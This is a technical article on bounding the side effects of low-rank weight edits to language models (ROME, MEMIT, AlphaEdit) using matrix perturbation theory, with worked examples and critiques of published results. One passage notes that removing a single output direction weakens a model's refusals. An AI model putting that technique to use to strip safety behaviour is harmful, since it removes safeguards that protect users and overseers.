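# Bounding the side effects of low-rank weight edits with matrix perturbation theory

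## Low-rank edits and the damage they can do

Model editing changes one thing a trained neural network does by directly altering a few of its weights, without retraining it. Most work on it changes single facts in language models. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-2-medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million parameters, to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The edit worked, but it also had an unintended effect. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the sentence with "Rome".

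That edit added a low-rank matrix to one of the model's weight matrices. Whoever makes such an edit knows both matrices, so they can calculate the size and direction of the change before running any tests. Matrix perturbation theory, a branch of linear algebra, bounds how much a matrix's behaviour can change when a small matrix is added to it. Can we use this theory to predict how much an edit will disturb everything else the model does, and to explain why damage builds up over successive edits?

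Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, applied perturbation theory to editing because the updates they computed were far smaller than the matrices being changed. But small updates can still do damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) describes thousands of edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, each made separately to the original model. A few of these edits produced models with extremely high perplexity, meaning they predicted ordinary text very badly, and the thirty worst also did markedly worse on unrelated tasks.

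### The edited matrix as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of blocks. Each token of text (a word or a piece of one) has a hidden state $h$, a vector to which every block adds two terms:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

The attention term $a^l$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m^l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately. Its first matrix expands the normalised hidden state, typically to four times its length. A nonlinear function then acts on each entry, and a second matrix $W$ maps the result back to the original length:

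$$m = Wk, \qquad k = \phi(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h))$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function and $\gamma$ is the normalisation, whose input differs slightly between models. Most factual editors change $W$, which maps a vector $k$, called the key, to a vector $v = Wk$, called the value.

The terms "key" and "value" go back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Each of their keys is fixed, belongs to a single hidden unit and detects a pattern in the text. Human annotators looked at the texts that most strongly triggered each of 160 keys in a 16-layer model, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead treat the whole activation vector as the key. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*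 (2025) also uses the word for activations, and this is the sense that matters for the algebra. On this view, $W$ is a linear memory that satisfies $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for many pairs at once, with the least possible total squared error.

Such a memory doesn't store facts about the Louvre separately from other facts. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer. The keys of different inputs are therefore likely to overlap, and a change aimed at one key will usually affect others.

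Meng and colleagues decided where to edit by corrupting the subject's name in a prompt and then restoring internal states one by one to see which brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. The key $k^{\ast}$ for an edit about the Louvre is therefore the activation at the last token of "Louvre", averaged over several random texts placed in front of it.

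### Rank, singular values and two norms

The simplest non-zero matrix is an outer product $ab^{\top}$ of two vectors, which has rank one. It maps a key $k$ to $a(b^{\top}k)$, the vector $a$ scaled by the inner product of $b$ and $k$. A sum of $r$ outer products has rank at most $r$.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of this kind, with the pieces neatly separated:

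$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The $a_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $b_i$. For each $i$, the matrix takes the part of its input along $b_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $a_i$. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Two measures of size follow from this. The spectral norm $\|M\|_2$ is the largest singular value, hence the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch anything. It gives a guarantee for every key, including keys that no test ever tried:

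$$\|\Delta W k\| \le \|\Delta W\|_2\,\|k\|$$

The Frobenius norm $\|M\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. An update with singular values 4 and 3 has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5. For a rank-one edit the two norms are equal, and for rank $r$ the Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{r}$ times the spectral norm. The choice between them therefore hardly matters for a single low-rank edit, but it starts to matter when many edits accumulate in different directions.

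### ROME: one fact, with an exact target

Suppose the editor already has the value $v_{\text{new}}$ that would make the model answer "Rome". Many matrices $\Delta W$ would send $k^{\ast}$ to that value. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, picks the one that disturbs other keys least on average. The quantity to minimise is the mean of $\|\Delta W k\|^2$ over keys $k$ from ordinary text. With the key covariance $C = \mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$, which the ROME experiments estimate from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia, that mean equals $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^{\top})$, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The solution, in the form given by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, is

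$$\Delta W = \left(v_{\text{new}} - Wk^{\ast}\right)\frac{(C^{-1}k^{\ast})^{\top}}{k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}}$$

Multiplying the update by $k^{\ast}$ makes the fraction 1 and leaves $r = v_{\text{new}} - Wk^{\ast}$, which is exactly what must be added to $Wk^{\ast}$ to reach the target $v_{\text{new}}$.

That it is also the least disturbing choice takes three lines. Any rival that hits the same target must equal $\Delta W + D$ for some matrix $D$ with $Dk^{\ast} = 0$. The rival's average squared disturbance is

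$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W C \Delta W^{\top}) + 2\operatorname{tr}(D C \Delta W^{\top}) + \operatorname{tr}(D C D^{\top})$$

In the middle term, $C$ cancels $C^{-1}$, leaving a multiple of $Dk^{\ast}r^{\top}$, which is zero. The last term, the average of $\|Dk\|^2$, cannot be negative, and if $C$ is invertible it is zero only when $D = 0$. Every rival edit therefore disturbs ordinary keys more, on average.

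A small average disturbance can hide large changes to rare keys, as a toy case with two-dimensional keys shows. Let $C$ have 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal, so that ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the second hardly at all, and let $k^{\ast} = (1,1)$. ROME's update is then $r\,(1, 100)/101$. It moves a key along the first direction, $(1,0)$, by about 1% of $r$, and a key along the second, $(0,1)$, by about 99%. An update that ignored $C$ would have moved both by half of $r$. ROME cuts the average squared disturbance by a factor of about 25 by shifting the change onto keys that Wikipedia text rarely produces, so the average will not reveal damage to anything important that depends on those keys.

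### MEMIT: many facts, with a compromise

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the missing amounts as the columns of $R$. It does not insist on hitting every target. It minimises a sum of two errors:

$$\|\Delta W K_1 - R\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W k\|^2$$

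The first term is the failure to store the new facts and the second is the disturbance to ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta W(\lambda C + K_1K_1^{\top}) = RK_1^{\top}$, and so

$$\Delta W = R K_1^{\top}\left(\lambda C + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the price of disturbance; for GPT-J the MEMIT experiments use 15,000. With a single fact the formula reduces to

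$$\Delta W = r\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^{\ast})^{\top}}{\lambda + k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}}$$

This is ROME's update with $\lambda$ added to the denominator. The update has the same direction but is shorter, so the edit falls short of its target by the fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast})$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the update approaches ROME's. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate weight on each of the two terms. One extreme of this weighting gives ROME, and the other gives the null-space constraint, under which the update can act only on directions that the stored keys leave unused.

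The MEMIT experiments also showed this trade-off. Raising $\lambda$ preserved unrelated answers better, but the model learned fewer of the new facts. The combined score was best with $\lambda$ at around 10,000.

In practice, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It edits them from lowest to highest and recomputes the activations after each edit, because a change in layer 3 alters the keys that reach layer 4. A MEMIT update is not always low-rank. Its rank can be as high as the number of facts, up to the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's hidden state, so a batch of 10,000 facts can produce a full-rank update. The formula still holds in that case, but arguments that rely on a small rank no longer apply.

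### Where the target value comes from

So far $v_{\text{new}}$ has been a given. The editor has to search for it, by gradient descent. The search starts from the current value $Wk^{\ast}$ and adds a correction $\delta$. It runs the rest of the model with the corrected vector in place, then adjusts $\delta$ step by step to make the desired answer $o$ more probable:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P\left(o \mid x_j + p;\; v = Wk^{\ast} + \delta\right)$$

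Here $p$ is the prompt to edit, and the $x_j$ are random texts placed before it so that the result does not depend on one context. ROME adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions after prompts such as "The Louvre is a", so that the model still treats the Louvre as a museum. Its search takes at most 20 steps. MEMIT runs a similar search for 25 steps on the hidden state at the last layer it edits, and on GPT-J it caps the correction at three quarters of that state's original length.

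The search for the new value doesn't account for other keys. The covariance $C$ enters only afterwards, when the editor writes the value into the matrix. Every ROME or MEMIT update is proportional to the difference between the new value and the old one, so a search that ends far from the old value produces a large edit, however well the least-squares step protects other keys. The search also runs on the current model, so earlier edits to $W$ change both its starting point and its solution. In the norm-anchor paper, Liu and colleagues found that the solved values grow as the edited matrix grows, and they attribute the collapse of repeatedly edited models to this feedback loop.

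### Other changes with the same form

Low-rank changes come from fine-tuning as well as fact editing. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with little compute by freezing $W$ and training two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ beside it. Merging the adapter into the model adds the low-rank matrix $BA$ to $W$. Some edits target safety behaviour directly. One known way to weaken a model's refusals is to remove a single direction $u$ from a matrix's output, which subtracts the rank-one matrix $uu^{\top}W$.

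The norms and the SVD apply unchanged to all of these, since they depend only on $\Delta W$. ROME's optimality does not carry over, because ordinary adapter training does not penalize disturbance measured by $C$ and commonly changes many matrices at once. The experimental evidence carries over even less readily. Nearly all of it comes from factual edits in models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and a model that still recalls capital cities correctly after an edit may no longer refuse the requests it refused before.

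### What counts as success and what counts as damage

Most evaluations of edited models use the same four measures. *SCAN* (2026), for example, describes all four. A record from CounterFact, the set of 21,919 false facts released with ROME, illustrates them. The edit changes the location of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Measure | What it asks | In the Gazi University case |
|---|---|---|
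| Efficacy (or reliability) | Does the edited prompt give the new answer? | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" should give Glasgow |
| Generality (or generalisation) | Do rephrasings give it too? | "Gazi University is headquartered in" should give Glasgow |
| Locality (or specificity) | Do unrelated prompts keep their old answers? | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" should still give Ankara |
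| General abilities | Does the model still do other tasks? | Scores on MMLU (a broad exam), mathematics problems and so on |

Locality is the most direct measure of side effects, but the usual versions of it are weak. CounterFact tests neighbours that share the old answer, on the reasoning that their keys lie close to the edited one. But a neighbour passes whenever the old answer, "Ankara", remains more probable than the new one, "Glasgow", even if the model now prefers "Istanbul" to both.

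Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made the test harder by putting the edited statement before each neighbour prompt. After a ROME edit, GPT-J's score fell from 0.79 on the standard prompts to 0.33 on the harder ones. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, so the harder prompts explain some of the edited model's drop, but not most of it.

An alternative is to ignore right and wrong and measure change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses two such measures. With $p$ for the original model's distribution over the next token and $p'$ for the edited model's, the first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

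$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

which is zero when the two agree completely. The second is top-$k$ overlap, the percentage of the original's $k$ most probable tokens that are still among the edited model's top $k$.

Measures of change can disagree badly with accuracy. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports MEMIT edits at several settings of $\lambda$. At the lowest, 1,500, one accuracy score based on true answers went from 38.6 before editing to 39.1 after, which suggests no damage. Yet the edited model kept its original top token on only 5.6% of the locality prompts. Measures of change are the natural choice for a perturbation bound because a limit on $\Delta W$ can limit how far outputs move, but doesn't determine whether the old answers were correct.

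Test results also depend on how the evaluator generates the answers. Many tests use teacher forcing. The evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while scoring the next one, so an early mistake can't affect later tokens. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with free generation. Reliability was lower under free generation for every method, and the weaker methods dropped the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) scores locality with both teacher forcing and free generation.

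There is no fixed list of tests for general abilities. Ma and colleagues test four: reasoning, summarisation, question answering and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* also checks whether an edited model abstains when it should and still responds safely to users, and these two checks are closer to what a safety case needs than any others here.

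### Batch and sequential editing

An editor with a thousand facts to change can proceed in two ways. Batch editing, or mass editing, computes all the changes together from the original model and applies them in one update. Sequential editing applies them one after another:

$$W_n = W_{n-1} + \Delta W_n$$

Each $\Delta W_n$ is computed from the model produced by the previous edits, so its missing amount is $v_{\text{new}} - W_{n-1}k^{\ast}$, and the search for its target value also runs on that model. Edits can also be applied in a sequence of small groups, which is intermediate between editing one at a time and editing all at once.

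Applying edits in sequence can give very different results from applying them in one batch, even though the formula for a sequence looks like a running total. In the 2022 MEMIT experiments, ROME applied one fact at a time did well up to 10 edits and was degrading by 32, whereas MEMIT stored 10,000 facts in one batch. That comparison changes both the method and the schedule, but Liu and colleagues, in their paper on sequential locate-then-edit, used MEMIT both ways on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with CounterFact facts. Applied sequentially, MEMIT failed after about 2,000 edits, and the model lost both the new facts and its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences. MEMIT still worked with 10,000 facts in one batch, so the number of facts alone cannot explain the failure.

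## Computing how far an edit changes its own layer

An edit adds $\Delta W$ to $W$, so for a key $k$ the matrix now returns

$$(W+\Delta W)k = Wk + \Delta W k$$

and the output has moved by exactly $\Delta W k$. Nothing here is approximate, and the edit doesn't have to be small. The same holds at every token of every text, whatever the text is about. Anyone who has both matrices can work out the change at this layer for any prompt with one multiplication. They can't run every prompt, though, so they need numbers that cover many keys at once.

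The identity assumes that the edit does not change $k$, which is true in the lowest edited layer. When MEMIT edits several layers, a higher layer receives a changed key $k'$, and its output changes by $\Delta W k' + W(k'-k)$. Only the first term comes from the layer's own edit; the second is damage from the edits to lower layers.

### From the worst case to the average

The crudest measure is the worst case, $\|\Delta W\|_2\|k\|$, which needs no data. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spectral norm is a poor measure of an update to the model's last matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. An update that adds the same amount to every score can have an arbitrarily large spectral norm without changing any probability. Factual editors change hidden layers, where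 the spectral norm does measure how far the layer's output can move.

A worst-case bound that covers every possible input also needs a cap on $\|k\|$. There is one because the normalisation before the MLP limits the length of its input vector, $W_{\text{in}}$ can stretch that vector by at most $\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2$, and the usual nonlinear functions don't enlarge the entries they act on. LLaMA-style MLPs multiply two such vectors entry by entry, so their cap is a product of two caps. The resulting guarantee holds even for inputs that an attacker designs, but it is very loose. A LLaMA3-8B key has 14,336 entries, so a key pointing in a random direction has only about 1/120 of its length along the direction that $\Delta W$ stretches most.

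For a rank-one edit there is no need to settle for the worst case. Write $\Delta W = r a^{\top}$, where $r$ is the change the editor wants in the output and $a$ is the input direction to which the edit responds. Then

$$\|\Delta W k\| = \|r\|\,|a^{\top}k|$$

exactly, at the cost of one inner product per key. The formula also fixes the direction of the damage. Every affected key moves along the same $r$, forwards or backwards depending on the sign of $a^{\top}k$. After the Louvre edit, $r$ is the change that makes "Rome" likely, so any other key with a positive $a^{\top}k$ gets a little of Rome too.

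Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the version for several edits at once. They write $\Delta W = UV^{\top}$, with the output vectors as the columns of $U$ and the input vectors as the columns of $V$, and bound the change to an activation $z$ by

$$\|\Delta W z\| \le \|U\|_2\,\|V^{\top}z\|$$

For a single edit, this bound is an equality. The paper presents it as a bound for activations that an edit should leave alone, but it defines the invariant subspace as everything perpendicular to the columns of $V$. For activations in that subspace, $V^{\top}z$ is zero and nothing changes. The bound therefore matters only for protected activations that overlap with $V$, which in practice are nearly all of the activations someone wants to protect.

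For judging the effect on ordinary text, the most useful measure is the average squared change, $\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^{\top})$, which is the quantity that ROME minimises. It applies to an edit of any rank, including a merged LoRA adapter. For a ROME edit it becomes very simple. Let $q = k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}$, so that $a = C^{-1}k^{\ast}/q$. Then

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Delta W C \Delta W^{\top}) = \|r\|^2\, a^{\top}Ca = \|r\|^2\,\frac{k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}\,C\,C^{-1}k^{\ast}}{q^2} = \frac{\|r\|^2}{k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}}$$

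Two numbers determine the average damage: the length $\|r\|$ of the requested change, and $q$, which measures how unusual the edited key is compared with keys from ordinary text. For a given $\|r\|$, editing a more unusual key does less damage. Over ordinary keys, $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ averages $\operatorname{tr}(C^{-1}C)$, the number of dimensions. If the edited key were typical for LLaMA3-8B, $q$ would be about 14,336 and the root-mean-square change about $\|r\|/120$. The real $q$ may well be lower, since $k^{\ast}$ is an average over several contexts and averaging removes some of what makes a key unusual.

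Gu and colleagues measured $\|r\|$, the length of the vector that ROME's search produces. It averaged about 2.8, compared with roughly 64 for a typical activation in a healthy model. Tightening the cap on the search from 4 to 0.75 cut the average length from 2.76 to 0.51. By the formula above, this reduction lowers the average squared disturbance almost thirtyfold, provided the edit still works.

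An average also limits how many keys can change a lot. If a share $p$ of keys moved by more than $t$, those keys alone would contribute more than $pt^2$ to the average squared change. This is Markov's inequality, and for a ROME edit it gives

$$P\left(\|\Delta W k\| > t\right) \le \frac{\|r\|^2}{t^2\; k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}}$$

Whatever the shape of the distribution, the layer's output changes by more than ten times the root-mean-square change for at most 1% of ordinary keys. Each token has its own key, however, so 1% amounts to ten tokens in a thousand-token document, and the inequality doesn't identify which ones.

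Several facts at once need a matrix in place of $q$. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, prove that the least disturbing edit that hits every target exactly is

$$\Delta W = R\left(K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1\right)^{-1}K_1^{\top}C^{-1}$$

The edit's average squared change is $\operatorname{tr}\left(R\,(K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1)^{-1}R^{\top}\right)$. If two of the edited keys nearly coincide but need different changes, $K_1^{\top}C^{-1}K_1$ is close to singular and the average becomes large. The proof also shows that weighting some output directions more than others would not alter the solution, because hitting every target exactly leaves no freedom on the output side. Editing methods of this kind therefore do not account for how later layers process the change.

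### A worked example in three dimensions

Take keys with three entries and let

$$C = \operatorname{diag}(4,\,1,\,0.01), \qquad k^{\ast} = (1,\,1,\,0.1), \qquad \|r\| = 3$$

Ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the last one hardly at all. Dividing each entry of $k^{\ast}$ by the matching entry of $C$ gives $C^{-1}k^{\ast} = (0.25,\,1,\,10)$, so $q = 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25$. The average squared change is $9/2.25 = 4$, so the root-mean-square change is 2.

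The spectral norm suggests a much larger change. Here $a = (1,\,4,\,40)/9$, which has length about 4.47, so $\|\Delta W\|_2 \approx 13.4$. A key of length one is changed by this much only if it points along $a$, which is almost exactly the direction that keys from ordinary text seldom take. The root-mean-square length of an ordinary key is $\sqrt{5.01} \approx 2.24$. For a key of that length, the worst-case change is about 30, fifteen times the typical one.

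Both figures are correct, and they describe different keys. Suppose the ordinary keys are the eight vectors $(\pm 2, \pm 1, \pm 0.1)$, each occurring equally often, which gives exactly this $C$. Their outputs then move by 3.33, 0.67, 0.67 or 2, depending on the signs. The output for the key $(0,0,1)$, which never occurs in the sample, moves by 13.3. The output for the edited key moves by only 3.

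Markov's inequality allows at most 11% of ordinary keys to move by more than 6. None of the eight moves that far, which is typical because the inequality is rarely tight. The little-used direction accounts for 0.2% of the keys' average squared length but 44% of the average squared change, so an evaluator who looked only at the directions where the keys are long would miss that 44%.

### Why low rank does not mean small disturbance

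Rank counts the independent directions in an edit but doesn't measure the edit's size. A rank-one edit to LLaMA3-8B doesn't change the layer's output for any key perpendicular to $a$, and those keys fill 14,335 of the 14,336 dimensions. But a key from real text almost always has some component along $a$, which the edit turns into a shift along $r$. By contrast, an edit of $0.001\,I$ has full rank but moves every output by only a thousandth of the key's length, far less than the rank-one edit in the example moves the output for any of the eight ordinary keys.

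Gu and colleagues also point out that a minimal-rank change need not cause minimal interference. When they removed from ROME's search the penalty that keeps the model treating the Louvre as a museum, locality on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, fell only from 98.39% to 98.28%. At least on that measure, the size of $r$ and the choice of $a$, rather than the penalty, seem to protect other keys in a single edit.

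They then added a penalty on overlap between the edit and five protected entities. ROME needed many more search steps, and with a penalty weight above 0.05 it failed to converge within 1,000 steps. They argue this happens because editing and protecting conflict unless the protected keys all point in the same direction as the edited key.

That explanation doesn't hold in general, because an edit can do both. Suppose $k^{\ast}$ is not a linear combination of the protected keys, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to all of them. Then $a = Pk^{\ast}/\|Pk^{\ast}\|^2$ satisfies $a^{\top}k^{\ast} = 1$ and has zero inner product with every protected key, so the edit produces the target output for $k^{\ast}$ and leaves the protected keys' outputs unchanged. Five protected keys span at most five of the more than 10,000 dimensions, so the condition on $k^{\ast}$ is easy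 to meet. The edit has spectral norm $\|r\|/\|Pk^{\ast}\|$, which grows as more of $k^{\ast}$ lies in the span of the protected keys.

### AlphaEdit's projection, step by step

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this idea to a very large set of protected keys. Their method has four steps.

1. Run 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and make their keys the columns of a matrix $K_0$.
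2. Compute $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which is $C$ up to a constant factor, and find its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the sample uses that direction.
3. Discard every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. Put the others into a matrix $\hat U$ and form $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$, which keeps the part of a key that lies in the remaining directions and deletes the rest.
4. Solve for an edit that acts only on $Pk$.

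With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, the solution is

$$\Delta W = R K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

If step 3 discarded every direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, $PK_0$ would be zero. The edited matrix would then return exactly the old output for every sampled key and every combination of them, however large the edit. Fang and colleagues prove this guarantee.

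Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^{\top}$ typically has full rank, so every direction is in use and an exact null space would leave no room for the edit. AlphaEdit therefore treats small eigenvalues as zero. A footnote in the AlphaEdit paper gives the cut-off as 0.01, while *BetaEdit* gives it as 0.02.

The cut-off makes the method possible, and it also ends the exact guarantee for most keys. The edit still preserves a key exactly if the key consists entirely of discarded directions. Any other key can move, by $\Delta W Pk$. Let $\mu_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $C$. Then

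$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta W k\|^2 = \sum_{\mu_i \le \tau}\mu_i\,\|\Delta W u_i\|^2 \le \tau\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

With $\tau = 0.02$, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.14 times the Frobenius norm of the edit. This guarantees a small change only if the edit's norm is also kept small. The effect of a fixed cut-off also depends on scale. Using the sum over 100,000 keys instead of the average multiplies every eigenvalue by 100,000, and a model with larger activations has more directions above any fixed cut-off.

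Confining an edit to null directions can give it a large norm. In the three-dimensional example, a cut-off of 0.02 counts only the last direction, with eigenvalue 0.01, as null. An edit confined to that direction that still reaches the target has $a = (0,\,0,\,10)$ and spectral norm 30.

| Key | Change under ROME | Change under the projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1, 0.1)$ | 3.33 | 3 |
| $(2, 1, -0.1)$ | 0.67 | 3 |
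| $(2, -1, 0.1)$ | 0.67 | 3 |
| $(2, -1, -0.1)$ | 2 | 3 |
| Root mean square over ordinary keys | 2 | 3 |
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | 13.3 | 30 |

The projected edit leaves the output unchanged for a key along the heavily used direction. But it changes the output for every ordinary key as much as for the edited one, because each ordinary key has a small component in the "null" direction, which the edit magnifies. Among exact edits, ROME's has the lowest average change. The example leaves out AlphaEdit's penalty on the size of the edit (the $I$ in the formula), which would make the edit smaller but cause it to miss the target.

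Something similar happens in a real model. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues measured $\|(W+\Delta W)K_0 - V_0\|_F$, where $V_0 = WK_0$ holds the original outputs. Squaring this norm and dividing by the number of keys gives the average change defined above. Over 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit's norm was nonzero, kept growing, and often exceeded MEMIT's.

### How many directions does AlphaEdit protect?

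Gu and colleagues write that the subspace AlphaEdit protects has fewer than 20 dimensions, out of more than 10,000. Their appendix reports the rank of a 14,336 by 14,336 matrix in each of layers 4 to 8, the layers that the preprint of *AlphaEdit* (2024) lists for LLaMA3. The rank falls from 14,326 in layer 4 to 14,293 in layer 8, which leaves between 10 and 43 dimensions, with fewer than 20 only in layer 4.

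A bigger problem is that the appendix is inconsistent about which matrix has these ranks. In some places it is the projector $P$, and in others it is $K_0K_0^{\top}$. If the ranks belong to $P$, AlphaEdit keeps edits out of 10 to 43 directions and allows them everywhere else. If they belong to $K_0K_0^{\top}$, the edits have to fit inside those 10 to 43 directions. The appendix then argues that new facts can hardly fit.

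The evidence favours $P$. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the projector AlphaEdit builds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its default threshold is almost the identity matrix, and that only a few dozen eigenvalues exceed the threshold. Also, 43 directions seem too few to hold the 2,000 facts that AlphaEdit stores with near-perfect efficacy, since an update confined to them has rank at most 43. So the claim of a tiny protected subspace is roughly right, but the appendix draws the wrong consequence from it. The small subspace leaves AlphaEdit plenty of room to edit but limits its guarantees to very few directions.

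When $P$ is close to the identity, AlphaEdit's formula is close to

$$\Delta W = RK_1^{\top}\left(K_pK_p^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top} + I\right)^{-1}$$

which is the MEMIT formula with the identity in place of the covariance, plus a term for earlier edits. Outside the few dozen forbidden directions, it penalises the size of the edit and pays no attention to which directions ordinary text uses.

Yang and colleagues tested this reading by switching the projector off. Efficacy, generalisation and locality stayed almost the same over most of the range of weights on the size penalty. Changing the penalty weight mattered far more. At a weight of $10^{-5}$, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and from $10^{-3}$ upwards they stayed bounded.

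Lowering the threshold so that $P$ removes more directions improved locality, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. This is expected from the expression $\|r\|/\|Pk^{\ast}\|$, because the removed directions also contain part of the edited key. Removing them shrinks $\|Pk^{\ast}\|$, so the edit must be larger or fall short of its target.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) uses a different rule for what counts as null. It sets aside the main directions until they hold 99% of the energy, meaning the total squared length of the inputs, and treats the rest as null. In Qwen2.5-3B this still left a substantial null space, and the estimate stabilized after about 512 examples for most layers. Under this rule, the root-mean-square change is at most a tenth of $\|\Delta W\|_2$ times the root-mean-square length of the inputs. Such a bound is more informative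 than the number of protected dimensions, which changes with the rule and means little without it.

### What the covariance leaves out

Every average above is an average over the text that went into $C$. For a ROME edit, there is a simple way to see what happens to a key from elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|\Delta W k\| \le \|r\|\sqrt{\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{\ast\top}C^{-1}k^{\ast}}}$$

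An edit can change the layer's output more at another key than at $k^{\ast}$ only if that key is more unusual than $k^{\ast}$, as measured by $C$. In the example, $(0,0,1)$ scores 100 against 2.25 for $k^{\ast}$, so the inequality allows a change of up to 20, and the actual change is 13.3. An evaluator can compute this score for any prompt to check whether the average is a useful guide to that prompt.

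An average over sampled keys can miss an edit's effect on rare inputs. A pattern that occurs once in a million tokens will probably not be among 100,000 sampled keys, and even if it is, it will barely affect the average.

The text used to compute the covariance can also lack whole domains. Kwon and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 20,000 batch edits to Qwen3-8B. The edited model solved 10.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, when the covariance came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when it came from text that the model itself had generated.

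They also made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2, a model whose pretraining data is public. Replacing Wikipedia with a sample of that data raised the mathematics score from 35.2% to 48.5% and a programming score from 14.0% to 23.8%. But a different sample of Wikipedia, from the Dolma corpus, raised the programming score to 23.2%, so most of that gain can't come from adding code to the sample. There is stronger evidence that the pretraining data itself helped with mathematics, since the score reached only 37.8% with the Dolma Wikipedia sample.

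The Qwen result is a little surprising because the projector $P$ is close to the identity, so it should hardly matter where $P$ comes from. One possible explanation is that Yang and colleagues compared the edits and their neighbours with the projector on and off, but did not include mathematics in that comparison. The few dozen forbidden directions are the most heavily used, and they might matter a good deal for mathematics without affecting locality. Qwen3-8B may also have more directions above the cut-off.

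Other languages raise the same problem. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes AlphaEdit's projector as built from English keys, so it protects another language only as far as that language's keys share directions with the English ones. Chat behaviour may be a harder case. Kwon and colleagues found that post-training shifts the text to which a model assigns high probability away from its pretraining data, and Wikipedia remains closer to the pretraining data. Models learn most of their refusals in post-training, so a covariance computed from Wikipedia is a poor basis for claims about refusals.

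Later edits also make the sample outdated. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) object in *EvoEdit* that AlphaEdit's fixed projector ignores the drift these edits cause. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) likewise say in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the guarantee is local to one snapshot of keys, and they found that refusal behaviour got worse after large numbers of edits.

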